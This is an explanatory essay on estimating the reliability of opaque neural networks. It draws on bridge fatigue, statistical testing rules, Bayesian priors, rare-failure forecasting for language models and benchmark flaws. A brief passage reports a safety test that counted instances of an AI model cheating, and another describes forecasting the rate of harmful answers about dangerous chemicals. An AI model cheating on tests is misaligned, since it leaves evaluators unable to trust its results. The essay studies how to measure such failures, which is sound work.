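# Judging the reliability of opaque learned systems without a theory of how they fail

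## What does it mean to judge a system without knowing how it fails?

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. To estimate it for a bridge or a pump, engineers use records of how such things have performed and an understanding of how they break. The makers of a neural network can collect records too, but they understand very little about how it fails. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, billions of them in the biggest systems. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to what the makers want. The finished network may sort X-rays or draft contracts very well, but it is an opaque learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and its makers cannot read its workings as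 rules.

Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. Whether anyone can judge these systems soundly without first learning how they fail is an open question, and answering it starts with establishing what a judgement of reliability has to contain.

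### Failure, conditions, evidence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes this definition and points out that someone still has to decide what "as required" means and which conditions matter. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) present a "reliability triangle" made up of a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. A claim of reliability needs all three before it can be assessed.

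A company might let a network decide which incoming invoices to pay, and the network might decide correctly 99% of the time. The company must first define what counts as a wrong decision. Paying a bill that nobody owed is clearly a failure. Paying the right amount after skipping an authorisation check is also a failure on Pan and colleagues' account, which covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, while passing a doubtful invoice to a person counts as a success. The operating conditions are the range and frequency of inputs and circumstances in use, including which suppliers send invoices, how often, and in what languages and layouts. The evidence holds only while the system and these conditions stay materially the same, so a new version of the network, or a new accounting program feeding it, can invalidate last year's figures.

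Overlooking the "stated amount of use" can reverse a comparison, as an example from Pan and colleagues shows. From December 2017 to November 2019, the self-driving cars that Waymo tested on California roads dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times, while those of its competitor Zoox dropped out 58 times. But the rate per thousand miles was 0.083 for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox, so Zoox's cars dropped out about seven times as often. Even these rates are a narrow measure, because a dropout is not a crash and the count misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over.

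### What a bridge engineer knows

Steel that carries a load easily once can crack under the same load repeated a million times. This is fatigue, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* (2015) reduces the fatigue life of a welded steel member to three quantities: the number of load cycles, the type of joint or attachment, and the stress range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. A reference manual from the same agency, the Federal Highway Administration, gives the formula

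N = A / S³

where N is the number of cycles to failure, S the stress range, and A a constant for each type of detail. Halve the stress range and the member lasts eight times as long. Below a certain threshold, cracks do not grow at all.

The choice of detail matters as much as the load. At a stress range of 100 megapascals, a rolled beam with an extra plate welded onto it lasts about 1 million cycles on average, and a girder welded together from three plates lasts over 8 million. If a thousand heavy trucks cross each day, with one cycle per truck, the first lasts less than three years and the second more than twenty. The engineer also knows where to look for cracks, because they grow from the small flaws and locked-in tension that welding leaves. Inspection is based on this knowledge. TxDOT's *Nonredundant Steel Tension Member Inspections*, a set of rules from the Texas transport department,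 requires inspectors to go within arm's length of steel tension members that have no backup, typically every 24 months. TxDOT's *Extended Inspection Interval* allows up to 48 months, but only if, among other criteria, those members contain no detail with a finite fatigue life.

Cracking at the end of a welded plate is a failure mode, a recurring way of failing with a common cause. The engineer has a theory of failure modes, an account of when and why a system fails that predicts failures not yet seen. Such a theory may describe mechanism or only behaviour. The bridge formula does some of each. Physics explains why cracks grow, but researchers found the constant A by fitting curves to test results, beginning with a programme on 531 beams and girders.

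The theory was also incomplete. After fractures in early welded bridges, designers avoided welding anything across a girder's tension flange, the edge strip that the load stretches. They cut the bracing plates short instead, which left a small flexible gap where sideways movement concentrated. In the 1970s engineers found cracks there that their load calculations had not anticipated. The precaution had caused the cracks, but once engineers understood how, they could identify every bridge with the same gap as at risk, including those that had not cracked yet. They could not have done this from a test record alone.

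Engineers apply this kind of knowledge through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts break a design into parts, list the ways each part can fail, and trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out the steps for the US military. Under NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024), analysts rate every failure mode from 1 to 5 for severity, for likelihood, and for the means of detecting or preventing it. The method requires a fairly detailed design. According to NASA's guide to the software version, the result also depends on what the analyst knows, and the list of failures may be incomplete.

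### Why a trained network comes without such a theory

An analyst who tried FMEA on the invoice network could not get past listing its parts. Engineers chose its general layout, training examples and measure of success, and they can describe all of these. But nobody assigned any single number in the network a job such as "read the date", so the analyst cannot ask what happens when that number fails to do its job. Pan and colleagues offer an FMEA for AI systems, with entries such as overconfidence, brittleness when the wording of a request changes, and drift in the incoming data. It is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it lists kinds of failure and does not tell an accounts department which of tomorrow's invoices the network will get wrong.

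Training also involves tradeoffs that nobody records. A system gives up something to do well elsewhere, such as accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose one supplier with an odd layout sends 1% of the invoices. Getting all of them wrong lowers the network's average accuracy by only one percentage point. If a setting that handles the odd layout would add slightly more errors on the other 99% than it removes, training for average accuracy favours getting that supplier's invoices wrong. Bridge designers also make tradeoffs, but they can look up beforehand how much strength the welded extra plate adds and how much it shortens fatigue life.

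Researchers can find some of a network's tradeoffs by measuring several qualities at once, but only tradeoffs among the qualities they choose to measure. CSET reports on a Stanford project that compared more than 500 image-recognition networks on five measures of reliability. Almost every change to the training improved one measure and left the others about the same. Starting from a network that had already learned a loosely related task improved robustness but slightly reduced accuracy on images like those in the training data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a different tradeoff among 15 language models tested as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones often gave equally consistent or more consistent results from run to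 run.

### One per cent of the invoices

Suppose the company processes 10,000 invoices a year and the network gets 100 wrong. Its accuracy is 99% whether the errors are scattered evenly across suppliers or all fall on one supplier with an odd layout who sends exactly 100 invoices. If they all fall on one supplier, a clerk can eliminate them by taking over that supplier's invoices; if they are scattered, the clerk has to recheck all 10,000. Accuracy would also drop to 90%, without any change in the network, if that one supplier grew to send a tenth of all invoices, whereas the rate of evenly scattered errors would stay at 1%. And if the one supplier's errors are wrongful approvals, the supplier may notice that every bill is approved.

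A systematic error recurs every time the company submits the same invoice, while a random error appears only some of the time. Errors that pile up on one supplier will usually be systematic, but scattered errors can be of either sort, since a network may fail every time on the same hundred unrelated invoices. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, switching off deliberate randomness wherever the model had a setting for it, and agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. They suggest rounding in the arithmetic and varying server load as possible sources.

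Which remedies work depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If they are random and independent, running every invoice three times and taking the majority decision cuts them from 100 a year to about three, but it does not reduce systematic errors. Consistent errors can even make a bad system look better than it is. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. A network that always fails on the same 1% of invoices scores a perfect 1, while one with a 1% chance of failing on any invoice scores about 0.96.

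The company would be far better off if the network could flag its own likely errors. A self-assessment is a person's or system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right or to succeed, and it can be good in two largely independent ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues sort decisions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks successes above failures. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly picked success has a higher score than a randomly picked failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

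Suppose the network attaches "99% sure" to every invoice. Its calibration is perfect, because it is right 99% of the time, but its discrimination is 0.5 if ties count as half, and the clerk can't tell which invoices to recheck. Another network attaches 60% to every correct decision and 50% to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, about 0.6 on the scale just described, but it is more useful to this company because the clerk can catch every error by rechecking everything below 55%. In real systems, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in recent models, but on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, discrimination had not clearly improved and had got worse in some of the newest models.

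### People are opaque too

A human bookkeeper is as opaque as a neural network. Nobody can find the rules of good bookkeeping by examining her brain, and she could not write down all the rules she follows. Examiners still license doctors, lawyers and pilots without knowing anything about their neurons.

Examiners know something about how people fail. Tired people skip lines, hurried people transpose digits, and someone who can handle a hard case can nearly always handle an easy one. Examinations implicitly rely on this rough behavioural theory of failure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading AI systems now pass licensing examinations in law and medicine but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. A pass therefore supports a weaker conclusion about a network than about a person with the same mark.

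The other kinds of evidence are much the same for the clerk and the network. An auditor can check a sample of past decisions and count the wrong ones. This assumes that next year's invoices will resemble the sample, and the rarer the failures, the larger the sample has to be. Self-reports are easier to get, since a manager can ask the clerk how sure she is or read the network's score, but they are of little use until someone has compared earlier reports with what happened. A consistency check compares a system's answers with one another, such as its decisions on the same invoice on Monday and Thursday, and doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the decisions differ, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree and both be wrong.

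The manager can also ask a second clerk, or buy a second network. If two networks each err on 1% of invoices, independently, both will err on one in 10,000. If their errors all fall on the same invoices, such as those from one supplier, both will err on one in 100. Errors are correlated when two systems make them together more often than they would by chance. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model had errors so strongly correlated that multiplying their failure rates was invalid.

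Long use can reveal failures under conditions that no tester thought of, provided those conditions arise and someone notices the failures. This kind of evidence favours the clerk somewhat, because she is still recognisably the person who did the work last year, while an update may have replaced the network that was in use then. It is less clear whether the clerk or the network has the advantage when we judge them by what we know of their mechanisms. Anyone who has a network's file can inspect every number in it, and no examiner can inspect a clerk's brain so completely, but researchers can so far interpret only part of what they find in the file.

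## How much does a clean test record prove?

Suppose the company in the invoice example tests its network on 3,000 past invoices, picked at random, and finds every decision correct. The company can work out how much this record proves without knowing how the network works, using the same arithmetic that applies to light bulbs or clerks. It needs a definition of failure and someone who can recognise one. It must also assume that the test cases are independent of one another, and that each kind of case comes up as often in the test as in use. The second assumption often fails, but we will accept it for now.

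### Three divided by the failure rate

If the network fails on a share p of invoices, it gets one invoice right with probability 1 − p and n in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. So 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p requires about 3/p tests without a failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Checking time at one minute each |
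|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 hours |

The company's 3,000 invoices therefore support a claim of at most one error in a thousand. At 10,000 invoices a year, that still allows ten errors a year.

A network whose true error rate is just under one in 1,000 satisfies the claim but will nearly always fail this test, because it has only about a 5% chance of processing 2,995 invoices without an error. At a rate of one in 10,000 the chance is 74%, and for a 95% chance the rate must be about one in 58,000. If the network makes one error, the company can still make the same claim, but only after about 4,700 tests in total with no second error.

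Developers can also accidentally invalidate the calculation by retraining the network after every failed test and trying again. Each retrained version is a new system, and an unreliable one may pass by chance. If twenty versions each err once in 1,000 cases on average, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass 2,995 tests without an error.

Independence between tests matters just as much. Running one invoice through the network 3,000 times may reveal random errors on that invoice but doesn't test the network on any others. And if the network treats all of a supplier's invoices alike, 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers amount to roughly 30 tests. Even if it passed them all, it could still fail on nearly a tenth of suppliers.

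### The next 3,000 invoices

"95% confidence" means that a network with a failure rate of p or worse would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. To get the probability that this particular network is good enough, which may not be 95%, the company has to start from a prior, a belief about the failure rate before any testing.

Someone who claims to know nothing might choose the uniform prior, which makes every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of n clean runs is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which works out at 1/(n + 1). The chance of 2n clean runs is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next n runs will be clean, given that the first n were:

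(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

After n clean tests, the chance of another n without an error is just over one half, however large n is. After 3,000 correct invoices, the company has about an even chance of seeing an error in the next 3,000. For a 99% chance of getting through a year of 10,000 invoices without an error, it would need about 990,000 clean tests.

The same prior also gives a probability of about 95% that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But even at a lower rate of one in 3,000, the next 3,000 invoices are more likely than not to include an error.

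### A billion hours

These numbers are manageable for invoices but not for the software that flies an aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers systems that must have a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over missions of one to ten hours. If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, the 3/p rule calls for three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years, and if one failed, the programmers would fix the fault and have a new program to test.

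Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the times between failures as programmers remove faults. They still require excessive testing, because a trend observed over thousands of hours is weak evidence about faults that show up once in a billion hours. The other way is to run several separately written programs and have them vote on the output. The calculated failure rate is very low if the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli questioned that assumption, and confirming it at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

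Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the Bayesian result. Someone with only a weak prior belief needs to have seen about a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that they wrote the earlier paper in response to a requirement of under 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or per cycle, for some safety-critical systems. A program may well be that reliable, but they argued in 1993 that such requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of what the state of the art can achieve, and more often near or beyond the limit of what it can demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification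 as "relatively modest".

Standards writers have acknowledged this difficulty but not resolved it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding safety level. Another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

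All of this concerned programs that people wrote and an assessor could read. With a neural network, the assessor has less evidence beyond the test record. But few networks have to meet aircraft requirements, and a company can run a network millions of times in a few days, though it usually can't check that many outputs.

### Starting from a belief

The uniform prior is too pessimistic for a well-made system, since it implies an expected failure rate of 50% before testing starts. An assessor with better information should be able to use it, but few assessors can justify a full probability distribution over failure rates. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that she can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them.

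Suppose she is willing to say "I am 90% sure that this network errs at most once in 10,000 invoices", and wants to claim a rate of at most one in 1,000. Write θ for her degree of belief (0.9), ε for the rate she believes in (0.0001) and p for the rate she wants to claim (0.001). In the worst case, if she is right, the network errs at exactly the rate ε, and if she is wrong, it errs just slightly more often than p, which makes it the hardest kind of bad network to catch. After n clean tests, her confidence in the claim is at least

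θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ at 0.9, she reaches 95% after about 830 clean tests, compared with 2,995 under the rule that uses no prior belief. With θ at 0.5, she needs about 3,270, slightly more than under that rule.

Clean tests also can't raise her guaranteed confidence if her only prior belief is in the claim itself. If all she can say is that she is 90% sure the rate is below one in 1,000, then ε equals p, the two likelihoods cancel, and her guaranteed confidence stays at 90% after any number of clean tests. The good networks she has in mind might all be just under that rate and the bad ones just over it, and clean tests would not distinguish them. To gain confidence, she needs some prior belief that the failure rate is lower than the bound she wants to prove.

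The method is most useful for a system that may have no faults at all. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program will never fail, then after n clean runs the chance that the next n are also clean is at least 97%, for any n. If she is 50% sure, the chance is at least 83%. If she is only 10% sure, the minimum drops to about 48%, close to what a uniform prior gives.

For a short conventional program, such a belief can come from a mathematical proof or a thorough review of the code. It is much harder to justify for a network. Nobody who has watched a network misread a slightly odd invoice will be 90% sure that it never fails, so the assessor can only believe that its error rate is low but above zero. The record of an earlier version could support that belief, if she has reason to think that the new version is no worse. But supporting 90% confidence in an error rate no higher than one in 10,000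 from tests alone takes about 23,000 tests without an error, so someone would still have had to run those tests on the earlier version.

The assessor could also look at the error rates of other networks built and checked in the same way. If 95 out of 100 erred less than once in 10,000 invoices over long service, she could reasonably be 90% confident that the next one would too. But she would need long, accurate records from a hundred comparable networks. The ordinary code around the network is probably the most promising source of evidence. If a fixed rule sends every invoice without a matching purchase order to a clerk, she can read the rule and justify a belief, but only about that kind of wrong payment.

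### From common failures to rare ones

A clean record also leaves out how likely each query was to fail. A language model, a network that produces text, usually picks its words partly at random, so a query that got a harmless answer in the test may have had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure it on a few hundred queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among many thousands.

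The forecast depends on an assumed shape for the tail, the part of the distribution where the riskiest queries lie. For each query with elicitation probability q, Jones and colleagues compute the score ψ = −log(−log q). They assume that among high scores the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

and they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. An invented example shows what the line implies. Say the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The number of zeros has gone from six to four, a drop of one third. The line predicts another drop of one third with each further tenfold increase, to about one in 460 for 10,000 queries and one in 60 for 100,000. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, supports this shape for a wide class of distributions,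 though not for all.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000 queries from the results of 100 to 1,000, using several Claude models from 2024. The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, yet the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02.

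For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, they predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They did not test what happens when users start asking different questions, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They think the trend would continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked.

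The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studies a simpler version of the problem, in which the inputs are random and the model's response to each input is fixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested three very small language models on eight kinds of random text. They chose words or word fragments that each model produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, rates they had measured by running about 4.3 billion samples. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, which in nearly all cases is too few for plain testing to produce the chosen output even once.

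Their more successful approach was importance sampling. With invoices, a tester could include odd layouts a thousand times as often as normal and count each failure on one of them as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, but the tester has to find some failures first. Their other approach uses the numbers inside the network just before it chooses its output. It splits each run's numbers into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This can give an estimate for a failure that nobody has seen, if the parts are close to independent.

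Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate, but they had adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. When they scored the raw estimates on the same models, importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, as a clean test record would. The recombination method overestimated, most of all for the rarest outputs.

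Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the problem into steps, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes six steps of one in ten. Each step after the first starts from the cases that came closest to the event in the step before. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered, and which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. An assessor who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm may do better with the method that tends to overestimate.

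Several newer methods work on larger models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a model with about eight billion adjustable numbers that further training had taught to compare secret passwords safely. The model typically has no failures in 2,000 runs before that training or in 2,000 after it, so those runs can't show whether the training helped. Counting failures directly takes a few hundred thousand runs. Reichherzer and colleagues instead exaggerate the reverse of the training's changes until failures become common (124 in 1,024 runs in one case) and measure how fast the failure rate is changing at that point. They then estimate the real model's failure rate by extending a straight line in the logarithm of the rate back to that model. Of 41 estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor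 of three, at failure rates down to about one in 100,000.

The straight line is again an assumption. In the password example it breaks down a little above the range used to fit it, and Reichherzer and colleagues say that part of the agreement there is luck. Their method also needs full access to the model before and after the extra training. Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to one query at a time. They steer the model's internal activity towards harmful answers and then reweight the outputs.

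Outsiders who can only send queries have fewer options. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models run on far too long. They again worked through steps of increasing severity, using as few as 200 evaluations. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and the estimates changed substantially when they changed that distribution. They warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

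All these methods save tests by assuming that rare failures continue a pattern visible in more common behaviour. Researchers can check this assumption only where they can run enough tests to count failures directly, which is where they need the methods least. The main worry is failures that have a separate cause. If the network wrongly approves any invoice containing a particular phrase, and no test case contains that phrase, a curve fitted to the test cases will not account for the failure. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Searching for a failure there is hopeless, but anyone who knows what the network computes can easily work out the probability of one.

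Reasoning from a network's structure in this way is still at an early stage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, reports a method that beats sampling without any test runs, but for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### What today's systems can show

Safety tests of current language models mostly rely on counting failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study that found no instances of one kind of cheating in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the 3/p rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure with this rate would occur more than a million times a day.

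On long tasks the problem starts much earlier, because the systems still fail often. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, it reports at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the time horizon by a factor of at least five.

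METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to success against the logarithm of task length. If the curve through 16 hours and 3 hours held at higher success rates, 99% success would come at tasks of about four minutes, and 99.9% at about 14 seconds. If the true 50% figure were 32 hours rather than 16, the 99% figure would fall to about 45 seconds. These figures are extrapolations, not measurements. Two points near the middle of a curve are little guide to its end, and a system with an impressive horizon can still fall far short of the 99% success that the company expects on invoices.

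Direct measurement would take a lot of human work. Showing 99% success on 16-hour tasks requires 299 runs without a failure, each on a different task. If a skilled person has to do each task once to establish its length, that takes nearly 4,800 hours before testing begins.

### When the test is wrong

The 3/p rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure and never mistakes a success for one. Published tests of AI systems often don't meet this assumption. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a program checks each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These make up 16% of the whole set. A flawless system could therefore fail up to 16% of the problems, so the set cannot distinguish a system that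 fails on one problem in ten from one that fails on one in 1,000. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could come partly from memory.

Errors in the other direction, which make a bad record look clean, are worse for a claim of reliability. In τ-bench, which tests AI systems as customer service agents, some tasks are impossible by design, and the right response is to leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that a program that returns empty answers passes 38% of the airline tasks.

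If 38% of the company's 3,000 test invoices were ones that any network would pass, only the other 1,860 would provide evidence about invoices a network could fail. The clean record would then support a failure rate of at most one in 620 on those, instead of one in 1,000. Missed failures also weaken the record. If the checker catches only a share d of the failures, the number of clean tests needed to support a failure rate of p rises from 3/p to 3/(pd), so a clerk who overlooks half the network's mistakes doubles the number needed.

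Answer-key mistakes that mark correct work as wrong set a harder limit, because more tests do not help. If the key is wrong for one invoice in 200, a perfect network will appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000. The company can check those 15 by hand and correct the key. But if the network learned from records containing the same mistakes, it may agree with the key on all 15. The test record will then show them as passes, and no one will have a reason to check them.

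## When does a test result hold outside the test?

The 3/p rule assumes that each kind of invoice comes up as often in use as in the test, which is rarely exactly true. It is also unclear what counts as a kind of invoice, and philosophers have argued about a version of that question for decades.

### One invoice, many success rates

Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998) objected in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that the theory does not settle which type of process to judge. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that it is a maple. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to many types: forming a belief by sight,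 recognising a maple by its leaves, or naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, since a window pane is solid. People are fairly good at the first, very good at the second and generally bad at the third.

Conee and Feldman required any rule for choosing the type to be principled, to give defensible verdicts, and to rest on reliability itself rather than on a prior opinion about which beliefs are justified. They looked for such a rule in common sense, in science and in context, and called the prospects "worse than bleak". Philosophers have since proposed many solutions, but whether any works is still unsettled, according to PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers.

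The invoice network raises the same problem. Suppose it made 30 errors on 3,000 test invoices, and a small supplier in Lisbon then sends a scanned bill with a handwritten date. The company could use any of at least four success rates to estimate how reliable the network will be on this bill.

| Class of invoice | Tested | Errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 3,000 | 30 | 99% |
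| Scanned | 600 | 18 | 97% |
| With a handwritten date | 50 | 10 | 80% |
| From this supplier | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The network's record on this supplier's invoices looks most relevant, but eight tests without an error can't rule out a failure rate of 31%. The narrowest class contains only this invoice, and a network without any randomness is either always right or always wrong on it.

The company can manage without a general rule because it has particular decisions to make. The 99% figure helps it decide whether to use the network at all, and the 80% figure whether a clerk should take over handwritten dates. But someone has to think of a class of invoices before the company can measure the network's accuracy on it. An accountant will think of handwritten dates, because people misread them too, but nobody would think to separately count invoices that list exactly seven items, even if the network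 went wrong on them.

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process has to be reliable only in circumstances close to the actual case, where a measure of similarity determines what counts as close. This is sensible for the Lisbon invoice, but two invoices that look alike to a clerk may affect the network very differently, and the company doesn't know enough about the network to choose the right measure.

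### When the mix changes

Once the company has fixed its classes, it can allow for changes in how common they are. If no kind of invoice is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times what it would be under the test's mix, because each kind's contribution to the failure rate grows by at most a factor of k. When the supplier with the odd layout grew from 1% of invoices to 10%, k was 10, and the error rate rose by the full factor, from 1% to 10%. After a change of that size, a clean record on 3,000 invoices supports a claim of at most one error in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If a supplier was missing from the test, k is infinite and the bound is useless.

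Researchers call such a change in the inputs a distribution shift. As Grote and colleagues explain, the standard mathematical guarantees of machine learning cover only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. Conditions can change on their own, as when the COVID-19 virus mutated and many early symptoms lost their predictive value. People's responses to the system can also change its inputs. Suppliers who discover that the network approves small bills may start splitting large ones, and some may search for tiny alterations that cause it to make errors.

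A fourth danger is that a network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. One example is the notes doctors have made in the margins of medical images.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose the company's clerks stamped every invoice they rejected, and the stamps show in the archived scans. One network learns to compare each invoice with its purchase order, while another learns to approve anything without a stamp. Both get all 3,000 archived invoices right, and both would get another 30,000 from the same archive right. But new invoices arrive before any clerk has stamped them, so the second network will approve them all.

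A test result can fail to hold in use whenever someone could reliably tell test inputs from real ones. In that case, for any network that works on both, another possible network does equally well on the test but behaves entirely differently in use. Neither more test data nor a better statistical method can distinguish the two, because the test data lacks the necessary information. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects almost every technical problem to be either tractable or intractable for a good reason, and this missing information is a good reason.

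How alike do the inputs have to be? Mix equal numbers of test inputs and real inputs, and let the best possible program guess which is which. If it is right with probability a, the failure rate in use can exceed the failure rate in the test by at most

2a − 1

At a = 0.5 the program is only guessing, and the two rates are equal. At 0.6 they may differ by 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most a tenth of a percentage point, a must not exceed 0.5005, and measuring even one program's accuracy that precisely takes nearly four million inputs. The bound describes the worst case, in which the network fails on exactly the inputs that are more common in use than in the test.

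In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network many times, changing only the random numbers that start the process. The copies scored almost the same on the usual test but differed much more on distorted images. Networks that graded eye scans showed a similar pattern when the scans came from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues called the training procedure underspecified because the data and the test score do not determine which of many different networks it will produce.

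The company can therefore test one copy of the network, retrain it on the same invoices and get the same score, yet the retrained network may handle a new scanner worse. Testing both versions with the new scanner would show the difference, but someone would have to think of doing so.

### When accuracy carries over

The worst case is rare in practice, because training doesn't pick at random among all the networks that fit the data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but networks that did better on the old ones generally also did better on the new ones.

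In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same relationship across many networks and changes of conditions. After they rescaled accuracy on the original test and accuracy under the new conditions with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the results fell close to a straight line.

A company could use such a line to predict how accurate a new network will be on unfamiliar data. Suppose two older networks scored 90% and 95% on its own invoices, and 80% and 88% on those of a firm it has just bought. The line through these points predicts that a new network with 98% on the company's own invoices will get 94% on the other firm's. The company would then have some warning that the error rate would triple. To draw the line, it needs correct answers for a sample of the other firm's invoices. Using the line to predict accuracies like 99.9% would extrapolate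 far beyond the data.

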